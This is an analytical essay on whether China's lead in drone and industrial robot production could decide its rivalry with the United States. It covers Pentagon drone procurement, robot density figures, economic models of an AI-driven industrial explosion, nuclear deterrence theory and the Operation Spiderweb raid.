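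The Pentagon chose ten winners for the second round in September and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them. To reach a total of 250,000, it would need to buy around 168,000 more in the remaining rounds. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the third round should begin about six months after the second, and the fourth about six months after that. If the firms chosen in the fourth round also get five months to deliver, some of their drones will arrive in 2028.

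Travis Metz, who has run the programme, says the country is starting from practically nothing. Kommersant also quotes Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine Corps pilot, who thinks a major war would require a million drones a month. That is 96 times the programme's planned rate of purchase for the two years from early 2026.

### Detroit

In November 2026 the Pentagon was talking to General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Magna about helping to build drones. According to *Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones* (Faisal, 2026), the companies would supply drone makers with motors, sensors and other components rather than assemble whole machines. The talks were at an early stage and nobody had signed a contract. GM was considering motors about the size of those in a riding lawn mower, which are far too big for an FPV drone but could suit larger types. *Pentagon reportedly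 in talks with GM, Ford to scale US military drone* (Betz, 2026) mentions profit margins as an obstacle.

Carmakers are a sensible choice because drone companies lack parts, which carmakers buy and make by the million. During the Second World War, Ford built B-24 bombers on a mile-long assembly line at Willow Run, near Detroit. But Ford began work on the plant in 1941 and didn't reach a rate of one bomber an hour until 1944.

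Zhang Guoxi, a Chinese scholar of international relations, sees the Pentagon's talks with carmakers as a sign of American weakness. Writing in the state-affiliated Global Times, Zhang argues that the United States lost suppliers and skilled workers as well as factories through mergers and offshoring after the Cold War, so the Pentagon has to "borrow a hen to lay eggs". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026) summarises Zhang's reasons for the carmakers' caution. They need their engineers to compete in electric cars, they may not want their brands on lethal weapons, and they can't be sure that the orders will outlast the present administration.

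Zhang has a political interest in describing American industry this way, but the point about orders is a strong one in peacetime. In early 1942 Washington ordered the car industry to stop making cars, and it could do something similar again. But by then the war would have started, and converting a plant would take at least six months.

The government also struggled at first to direct that wartime economy. Some shipyards hoarded 18 months' supply of steel while others couldn't finish escort vessels for lack of it. The War Production Board tried to track 36 critical materials, but it overloaded contractors with paperwork and the armed services ignored its limits. It did better after it concentrated on steel, aluminium and copper. In a drone war, the equivalents might be magnets, motors and battery cells.

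### Can the market do it?

In June 2025, soon after Ukraine's truck-borne raid on Russia's bombers, participants in an online discussion argued about whether American industry would catch up if the government bought enough drones. The main optimist thought it probably would, and put the chance of a long-run American advantage in drone manufacturing at about 65 per cent if Washington spent heavily. The optimist argued that firms would respond quickly to large orders because the United States designs most of the world's advanced weapons and has a healthier market economy than China. A defence budget of roughly $1 trillion could in principle buy 100 million drones at $10,000 each.

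Critics replied that China was already producing around 20 times as many drones, and that its market works well enough for companies like DJI and the carmaker BYD to beat foreign rivals after fierce competition at home. They added that American military drones often cost much more than $10,000, and one cited a sale of 291 long-range drones to Taiwan for $300 million, or about $1 million each. Another expected the loss of Chinese parts to create bottlenecks lasting years, however much money was available. The same critic admitted having been wrong about the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose Arizona factory had done better than expected.

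Events since then have partly supported both sides. Money did attract firms. About 25 companies competed in the first round of Drone Dominance, and the Pentagon invited 49 to bring 79 different drones to the qualifier for the second. The programme's prices are well below $10,000. Next year's draft defence budget, which Congress had not yet approved at the end of October, contains about $17 billion for buying uncrewed systems. A tenth of that would buy more than 560,000 drones at $3,000 each, so money is unlikely to be the main constraint.

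Parts makers have responded more slowly than assemblers. The US Army did not open its own drone motor line, at a depot in Pennsylvania, until 30 June 2026, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency. The Federal Communications Commission's December 2025 ban on new foreign drones and key components may help over time. It opens the home market to American firms, as Miller (2026) pointed out in the Financial Times. In the short run, however, those firms have more customers competing for the same scarce parts.

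The optimist also predicted that within a year the best small drones would be American, though expensive. A British-Ukrainian design won the first Gauntlet, and American companies came first in both parts of the second. No Chinese firms took part, so neither result settles whether the prediction was right. The 65 per cent estimate was about the long run, and an advantage that arrives after six years would be of little use in a war that starts in two years.

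### Stockpiles that go out of date

A country with slow factories could build drones early and store them, but stockpiling drones is harder than stockpiling shells because drone designs become outdated quickly. In Ukraine, for example, Russian jamming defeated some American drones.

The Pentagon's drone contests show how fast designs improve. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of the drones flew 10 km. About six months later, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 km. The tests weren't identical, but the Pentagon was still waiting for many of its first-round drones when the better ones appeared.

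Ageing limits how many useful drones a country can stockpile. If it builds P drones a month and each stays useful for L months, it can never have more than P × L useful drones. Buying 250,000 drones over two years means building about 10,400 a month. At that rate, the country ends up with all 250,000 if each drone stays useful for two years, but never has more than about 62,500 useful drones if each lasts six months.

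Because drones age quickly, the size of a useful stockpile depends on recent production, and a slow producer can't make up for low output by starting early. Under the same six-month limit, a rival building 500,000 a month would have up to 3 million useful drones. This applies to China too, since factories that could switch to military drones but haven't done so add nothing to its stockpile on the first day.

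Some drones stay useful longer than others. An FPV drone depends on a radio link that the enemy keeps trying to jam, whereas a one-way attack drone flies to a fixed target and needs little outside contact. Russia has used one such drone, the Shahed, since 2022, and has kept it dangerous by changing its antennas and the height at which it flies. Even within an FPV drone, the frame, motors and propellers go out of date slowly, while the radio and software may need replacing every few weeks. An army could store the longer-lasting parts and add current electronics when it needed the drones, although lithium batteries gradually lose capacity in storage.

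Another approach is to maintain the ability to build drones. The government would pay firms to keep a small production line running, update the design regularly and hold enough parts to expand production at once. Orders like the Gauntlets, repeated every six months or so, come fairly close to this. But a design is useful in a crisis only if other factories can read it, and *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* warns that American machine shops often can't use one another's digital files. The Pentagon has six separate logistics systems that can't exchange data. China is building a network called the Industrial Internet to track goods as they move through its supply chains, which could also help it direct a wartime economy.

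The pace of change may not last. In an email published by Marginal Revolution as *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* (2024), Vernon argued that organisations with real factories, specialised components and AI should gain the advantage if it slows. While designs change every few weeks, a workshop near the front can keep up with a large factory that needs time to retool. Once designs settle, the large factory's lower prices give it the advantage.

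Autonomy could make small drones worth stockpiling. *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* describes today's reliance on jamming as temporary, because drones that need no communication link are coming. They would still have to cope with decoys, guns and interceptors, but removing the link would remove the main reason small drones go out of date so fast. The country with the most factory capacity could then build the largest stockpile. The United States would gain from this only if it filled its warehouses in the years before a war.

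## Robots in the economy and robots that build robots

The factories that would fill those warehouses rely more and more on robots. Supporters of the economic half of the claim argue that the country with the most robots will make more goods at lower cost and so outgrow its rivals. Some go further, arguing that robots will soon build more robots and that production could then double every year or so instead of every few decades.

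### Who has the robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the standard count. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024. China installed 59 per cent of them. The last column of the table gives robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers, from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish report on IFR's newest figures.

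| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

China installed nine times as many robots as the United States, but by the newer figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), American factories have two-thirds more robots per worker. Older IFR rankings put China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, so IFR has evidently switched to a much larger count of Chinese workers. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) put the Chinese stock at 2,027,000 in 2024. That stock, plus the robots added since, implies a workforce of about 120 million at the new density.

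On that basis, China added roughly 30 robots for every 10,000 factory workers in 2025, as did the United States, which has about 12.7 million factory workers. China's lead therefore comes more from the size of its industry than from a greater willingness to automate. But China started from a lower robot density, which has risen by 147 per cent since 2020, compared with 24 per cent in North America.

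Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots that China installed, about a third of the world total that year. Their share of the home market fell from 57 to 55 per cent because foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27 per cent and Chinese suppliers' by only 15, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The biggest buyers were electronics firms (96,400), carmakers (78,900) and metal and machinery companies (78,700). In a war, these industries could also make circuit boards, motors and airframes for drones. China's leaders have made robots a main driver of growth in their five-year plan to 2030, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

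### What a robot adds to output

*Robots at Work* (2018), by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, provides the best-known estimate of how robots affect productivity. It compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. That is a respectable gain from one kind of machine, but over 20 years it compounds to only about 7 per cent, too little to settle a rivalry between the United States and China. Those robots welded and lifted under fixed programs, but machines that could do most manual jobs might add far more.

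Evidence on exports is harder to interpret because cause and effect run both ways. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Companies that bought robots raised their output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years. But those companies had already been outperforming the others, and exporters were more likely to buy robots.

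China's car industry looks similar. Its carmakers installed 38 per cent more robots in 2025, while their sales abroad were booming, and the growth in orders and in robots probably reinforced each other. Brazil's car industry installed three times as many robots as the year before, and the IFR thinks the likely reason is that Chinese carmakers were building plants there.

Japan and Germany both have more than twice China's robot density but have grown slowly for years, so having many robots does not guarantee fast economic growth.

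### Robots and an ageing China

China's working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade, and some analysts expect this to end the country's rise. If the number of Chinese factory workers fell by 1 per cent a year, or about 1.2 million people, and China kept installing 354,000 robots a year, each new robot would have to do the work of three to four people to make up the loss. A welding robot that runs for three shifts a day could do that. Robots could therefore plausibly keep factory output steady as the workforce shrinks, but fewer robots would be left to increase output.

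In *Secular Stagnation?* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared countries between 1990 and 2015 and found no sign that the faster-ageing ones had grown more slowly in output per person. They explain this by arguing that a shortage of workers pushes companies to automate, and IFR's forecast for China, as Xinhua reports it, rests partly on the same effect. But great powers also compete on total output, and a falling population still reduces it.

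Industrial robots also do little of the work that an ageing population creates. A growing number of old people need washing, feeding and lifting, which a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can't do. Hopes for automating care work rest on robots that can move around among people.

### Humanoids and four-legged robots

Few such machines exist. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots and 81,000 four-legged ones in 2025. Yearly output had been doubling every six months for humanoids, every ten months for four-legged robots, and every eight years for robotic arms. If the humanoid trend continued, manufacturers would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, since the trend starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing because they could do little useful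 work.

The trend for four-legged robots is better evidence because companies buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Unitree, a Chinese firm with about 40 per cent of that market, helped push prices more than 90 per cent below those of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics. The cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

A shortage of precision gears would limit a sudden expansion of robot production. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each large joint needs a reducer, a compact gearbox that lowers the speed and increases the force. Denain and Rivière's basic humanoid uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads at joints such as the thighs. About 3 million of these are made worldwide each year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. The supply of another type, common in elbows, would limit production to the same number. The limit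 for four-legged robots is about 750,000 a year.

If all 500,000 humanoids built in a year worked around the clock as well as people do, each would work as many hours as four or five people. Together they would replace about 2.2 million workers, less than 2 per cent of China's factory workforce. Dexterous hands would limit production further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, a humanoid could need three times as many reducers.

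Gear makers can expand, though. Their tolerances are measured in thousandths of a millimetre, far looser than a chip factory's, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily and undercutting the Japanese incumbents. Denain and Rivière think the world could build 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by late 2030 if demand surged as in their drone scenario, or 5 to 10 million if gear production also grew aggressively. Building ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Small drones avoid the gear shortage because their motors turn the propellers directly.

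### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, considers what would happen if people didn't. It describes three stages of self-reinforcing growth in physical output.

At first, AI would direct human workers. Software could watch each worker through a phone or camera and give advice in real time, while other software plans whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a roughly tenfold increase. But these factors overlap, since leading companies produce more partly because they already have better workers and machines. The millions of extra manual workers would also need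 tools.

In the next stage, robots do all the physical work, including making robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and more factories, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar measure progress at this stage by the robot doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's stock took six years. At the 9 per cent growth that IFR recorded in 2025, the next would take about eight.

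The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build other things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time. This is weak evidence about machines, because animals can reproduce without making industrial materials such as steel.

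They also expect growth to accelerate, because costs fall as cumulative output rises (Wright's law). They think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If that took three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so growth would have to hit a physical limit well before then.

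### How they get to a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time under full automation in two ways. One compares factories with what they produce. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and machines. If all of that value went into new factories, they could replace their own capital in

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The estimate leaves out human labour, which is roughly half of the cost of making new capital. Davidson and Hadshar think automated factories would more than make up for this by running day and night. They then assume that expert AI management would raise output two to four times, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

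The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers might halve that.

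Both methods use today's prices. The first treats a dollar of medicine or breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools. The second values robots at the wage of scarce human workers, although that labour would soon become cheap if the number of robots doubled every year.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of robots by 1,024, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about ten.

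### Binder's input-output tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses a record of what each industry needs instead of dollar totals. He assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Such an AI could also operate robots. He assumes no other new technology.

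The US government's input-output tables show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest that such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

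An economy with a single product shows the idea. Suppose that making one unit a year uses up m units of materials and requires k units of equipment, of which a fraction w wears out each year. The economy then grows at

g = (1 − m)/k − w

If m is 0.5, k is 0.6 and w is 0.1, g is about 0.73 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.73 years, or about 11 months. With hundreds of industries, m and k become tables, and the calculation also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest. That mix is heavy on metals and machinery and light on consumer goods.

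Robots and computers then replace workers as further purchases that each industry has to make. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Binder prices a robot at $30,000. Working round the clock at $30 an hour, it earns that back in six weeks. With factories running at an emergency pace, the growth rate comes to 0.788 a year, a doubling in about ten and a half months. His other cases are slower or faster:

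| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, everything reinvested | about 1 year |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, factories at today's pace | just over 2 years |
| Production methods redesigned for robots | 4–8 months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, in which Binder assumes that factories can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods because labour would no longer be scarce.

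The figures hold up well if robots cost more, but it is less certain that they would if computing did. Binder uses a published estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude, and his pessimistic case covers only one of them. He accepts that growth could slow badly if computing cost a thousand times more, but he expects computing costs to fall quickly.

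He couldn't find reliable input-output data for China. But he expects that its economy would grow somewhat faster under full automation because it now uses more labour, so robots would release more of its capacity.

Today's economies could not reach these rates immediately. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*. Binder finds that total output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. By this reasoning, China would have to change its economy less than the United States would, because it already makes more steel, machinery and power equipment.

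### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose country A has four times as many robots as country B. A's stock doubles every year and B's every nine months.

| Year | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 256 | 256 |
| 9 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

B draws level after six years and has twice as many robots three years later. If A starts with L times as many as B and their doubling times in years are d_A and d_B, B catches up after

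t = log₂ L / (1/d_B − 1/d_A)

years. A large lead adds surprisingly little time, because each further doubling of A's lead delays B by only three years at these rates. China's ninefold lead in robot installations would last a little under ten years, and its sixtyfold lead in drone output, on the estimates for China and the United States given earlier, about 18.

In a rivalry that lasts for decades, a faster growth rate therefore matters more than a large head start. But A stays ahead for the first six years and still has twice as many robots in year three, and its government might use that lead before losing it. B's stock would also have to grow 256-fold in those six years, whereas Binder calculates that a fourfold increase in the economy's capital would use up most of the world's oil.

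Neither country is growing at anything like these rates. In 2025 China's installations rose faster than America's, so the gap widened.

### Better machines or more factories

Analysts disagree over whether a lead in AI or a lead in industry would produce faster growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to transform thinking before it transforms manufacturing. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas millions of robots would take years to build. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if the explosion is fast, a country that leads in both AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

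The country that leads in AI could grow faster by using it to design better factories and robots. Clever software can also make up for crude hardware. Denain and Rivière point to the American company Physical Intelligence, whose robots do precise work with simple grippers. If better designs let the AI leader double its output every six months while its rival needed a year, the leader would erase a fourfold disadvantage in output in two years.

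The opposite view is that AI still needs factories, electricity and permission to build. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast recorded in January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments have a built-in advantage in industrial growth, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power.

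A rival could catch up with the AI leader by reinvesting more of its output. By Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests everything doubles in about 12 months, and one that reinvests half doubles in 20. If the leader starts its explosion two years early, it will have four times the rival's output when the rival starts. If the leader then spends half of its output on its citizens while the rival reinvests everything, the rival would catch up in five years. China already invests about 40 per cent of its national income, roughly twice the American share. Binder doubts that this difference in investment would last, since he expects competition to push every country to reinvest most of its output.

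A lead in AI may also be easier to lose than a lead in industry, because a rival can steal a model's files in hours or learn from published research, but has to build its own steelworks. However, AI needs advanced chips, which China still struggles to make. A reader of Part 1 argued that chip production would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a self-reproducing economy needs. If the reader is right, the countries that control chipmaking could slow China's robot production no matter how many factories it has.

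In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a state that sees a rival close to dominance in AI to attack the rival's AI projects, first with cyberattacks and possibly by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If they are right, the leader in AI might never get the years it needs to turn better designs into more factories. They also want the United States to make advanced chips at home and secure its supply of drones, so they don't treat a lead in AI as a substitute for industry.

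Davidson and MacAskill think the winner of the industrial race could also gain a technological lead. They argue that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. The order of the two races would then matter less, because a country that fell behind in AI but grew faster could later afford far more research.

### From possible to likely

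Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder writes in Part 1 that predictions of slow growth may be right, but only if full automation never happens.

The robot industry expects only steady growth this decade. IFR forecasts that yearly installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year, a rate that would double them in ten years. For China it expects growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year. IFR assumes that robots will remain roughly what they are now, so its forecasts would miss a sudden jump in ability. They do show that companies have not yet found general-purpose robots useful enough to order in bulk.

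Energy is the hardest physical limit on growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment would take to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything it uses indirectly. No economy can grow faster than its slowest essential industry allows, and with current technology energy is the slowest. A commenter on the forum LessWrong similarly objected to *The Industrial Explosion* that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels would take longer to double than Davidson and Hadshar suggest. Raw materials matter less, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. China has the world's largest electricity industry, so an energy limit would probably favour China.

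Some work may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the one that remained. This assumes that people can retrain quickly, but a nurse or an accountant can't replace a specialist toolmaker within a few months.

Governments could also slow the explosion through safety rules, planning laws or protection for workers. Binder told Forethought that competition would make such restraint hard to sustain. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, investors would build in a neighbouring one. If the United States gave them up while China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base.

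He is also relaxed about how long companies would take to adopt the technology. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he writes, so a few more years are "a rounding error". That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but much less so for two rivals. By his own estimate, if permits, power connections and cautious managers delayed one country two years longer than its rival, it would start with a quarter of the rival's output.

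## Nuclear weapons and what production can settle

A country with four times its rival's output could once expect to win a long war outright. By the end of 1945 the Allies had far outproduced Germany and Japan, destroyed their armed forces and occupied both countries, neither of which could do comparable harm to American cities. The last premise, that outproducing a rival settles the rivalry, assumes that a great power can still end a war this way.

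### The nuclear objection

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, made an argument in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that implies production can't decide competition between great powers if each has a secure second strike, meaning that it can absorb the worst attack the other can make and still destroy the attacker's society. Suppose countries A and B both have this ability. If A wins every battle and B's army collapses, B can still destroy A, so A can't safely march on B's capital or demand its surrender. More factories let A do more harm to B, but they don't reduce the harm B can do to A. Jervis therefore expected disputes between such countries to depend very little on the balance of conventional forces, which is the balance that drones might change.

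In *Book Review Roundtable*, introduced by Gavin, four scholars reassess the book thirty years later. One of them, Charles Glaser, explains why the condition is hard to undo. An attacker can bring down a society by hitting only tens to a few hundred cities, industrial centres and other hubs, and a rich state can afford far more warheads than that. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed about 10,000 strategic warheads. To be safe, a state would therefore have to destroy almost all of its opponent's arsenal. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia now deploys about 1,796 strategic warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy 94 per cent of them to leave only 100.

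Production could in theory get around this if a country built enough interceptors to stop the retaliation. In 1989 Jervis called a shield that could protect a whole society "impossible in this century if not forever", though Glaser points out that the difference between a couple of decades and forever matters a great deal. Even a shield that stopped 95 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads would let about 90 through, and Russia could double the number getting through by doubling its arsenal. The country building the shield would need an enormous industrial lead, perhaps the kind that an industrial explosion in only one country would produce.

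### Competing and losing below the threshold

Lieber and Press (2020) point out in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that nuclear-armed states have kept up their arms races and most of their alliances, which they should not have needed if nuclear weapons made conquest impossible. They argue that a secure second strike is hard to achieve and may not last, because better sensors, more accurate weapons and AI make it easier to find and destroy an enemy's missiles. A small arsenal might also invite a nuclear attack once a war had begun, since the enemy would want to remove the threat.

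This is good evidence about what governments believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. Jervis thought leaders kept applying ideas from before 1945 after those ideas had stopped working. Historical research has since strengthened the sceptics' case by showing that American forces tracked Soviet ones better during the Cold War than outsiders had realised. Even so, *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023), a review of four sceptical books including Lieber and Press's, finds that all four accept that major war between nuclear states is less likely.

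A nuclear state can also lose a war without losing its independence. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using their nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought over mountain positions in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan gave up the ground it had taken. The safer two countries feel from all-out nuclear war, the freer they are to fight smaller wars, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Jervis replied that the risk of escalation never falls to zero, so it restrains small wars too. Glaser agrees, but thinks Jervis went too far in treating conventional strength as almost useless.

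A simple inequality shows which losses a nuclear state might accept. Let V be the value of what it is losing, q the chance that using a nuclear weapon would save it, D the cost of a general nuclear war and p the chance that one would follow. Escalation is worthwhile only if

qV > pD

Suppose the value of what the losing side could save by escalating (V) is 1 per cent of the damage it would suffer in a general war (D), and escalation has a 50 per cent chance of working. The losing side should then escalate only if the risk of general war is below 0.5 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities in a crisis, but the calculation explains why a government might give up a distant ally but never its own capital. As V approaches D, the threat to escalate becomes believable.

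### Smith's dilemma

In a late 2024 essay on Noahpinion, Smith applies this problem to a war in which the United States and its allies have used up their munitions and can't make more. They would have to "escalate to nuclear war" or lose to China, and Smith counts both as defeats. The dilemma is real when the stakes are limited. In a war over Taiwan, for example, an American president with no missiles left might well decide that the island was not worth the risk to American cities.

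Defeat covers a wide range of outcomes, though, and Smith's list of what China might then demand includes most of them. It starts with Taiwan and the South China Sea, then adds Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, and the Japanese island of Okinawa. After those come humiliating treaties for Japan and Europe, and privileged access to the world's minerals, fossil fuels and food. India has nuclear weapons, and Okinawa houses American troops. Each further demand raises V for the losing side, so China would have more reason to fear that its opponent would use nuclear weapons rather than accept defeat, and more reason to stop early. The loser of the first campaign could also agree to a truce and rebuild, or fight on with a blockade.

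Smith doesn't mention nuclear weapons in the 2026 essay that DeLong republished, so its argument has no such limit. Smith quotes Azhnyuk, who describes China arriving off any coast, "be it Taiwan or be it California", with millions of drones on cargo vessels. This is a serious threat to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. But if China attacked California, the United States could destroy every large Chinese city, however many drones the ships carried.

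### Output without a war

A lead in production could also matter if nobody fought. A country that can replace its losses quickly may deter an attacker who was counting on a short war. Either side could deter the other this way, so an American drone industry could help protect Taiwan even if its drones were never used in battle.

A country can also use its factories for coercion, by threatening to withhold what they make. China refines 99.9 per cent of the world's dysprosium, a metal used in the capacitors of advanced chips, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. China could therefore choke American chip production, but for now it would also harm itself, because its own AI companies rely on smuggled American-designed chips. Selling arms and robots also creates influence, because buyers need spare parts, software and training. But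 that influence is limited too. Companies in the United Arab Emirates, for example, have shown interest in a Chinese police robot, while their government has agreed to host a huge American-backed data centre.

Smith makes the boldest claim, that most countries would give China what it wanted because they expected to lose. Avey cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear weapons help states to deter attacks but not to force concessions, largely because defenders care more about what they already hold. Industrial strength may work the same way, protecting China much better than it would help China win new territory.

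Smith's claim would have good evidence if a government gave up territory or changed its policy under Chinese pressure, its officials said privately that they could not replace their weapons fast enough, and trade and geography did not explain the decision well. For deterrence, the evidence would be records showing that a government cancelled a war plan because of the enemy's factories, but governments usually keep such papers secret for decades. The absence of a war proves little, because nuclear weapons and trade also discourage war. So far, the most visible responses to China's lead do not suggest surrender. The United States has banned new foreign drones and begun buying its own, and Taiwan has set a target of 180,000 drones a year. However, two years is a short time to judge by, and a country can rearm in public while becoming more cautious in private.

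### Operation Spiderweb

The nuclear objection assumes that the arsenals are safe. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used small drones to attack bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear arsenal, in a raid called Operation Spiderweb. The Security Service of Ukraine spent 18 months planning the raid and sent 117 FPV drones against five air bases. Trucks carried the drones in containers whose roofs opened by remote control. The drones sent data over Russia's mobile phone networks, so their pilots may have been in Ukraine, and some drones that lost their signal finished the flight under software control. The attack on one base, Ukrainka in the far east, failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

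CBS News (2025) reports that Ukrainian officials claimed to have destroyed 41 bombers. According to Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025), the original claim was only that 41 targets were attacked. Reuters' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025) reports the American and Russian versions. Janes analysts made the most careful public count, in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by matching video of the attack to satellite images taken before and after it.

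| Source | Aircraft destroyed | Other damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials | 41 (or 41 attacked) | – |
| American officials, in Reuters | about 10 | up to 20 hit in all |
| Janes | 12 | 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
| Liang | 12 (11 bombers, 1 cargo plane) | – |
| Russian deputy foreign minister, in Reuters | none | some damaged, to be repaired |

Satellite images rule out Russia's account, and the independent counts agree closely. Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft destroyed. It put the loss at a third of Russia's bomber fleet. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* gave an early estimate of 18 per cent or more, assuming about 20 bombers were lost. With the 11 that Janes and Liang count, the same method gives about 10 per cent, which agrees with the estimate by OSW, the Polish institute.

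Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so the seven Tu-95s that burned represent at least seven years of production, as Starchak (2025) calculates in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine built 117 drones of all types every 15 minutes. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, nevertheless expected the raid to have a negligible effect on the course of the war.

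### Bombers, silos and submarines

The raid barely reduced Russia's ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and about 200 assigned to bombers. If Russia lost every bomber, 1,596 warheads would remain.

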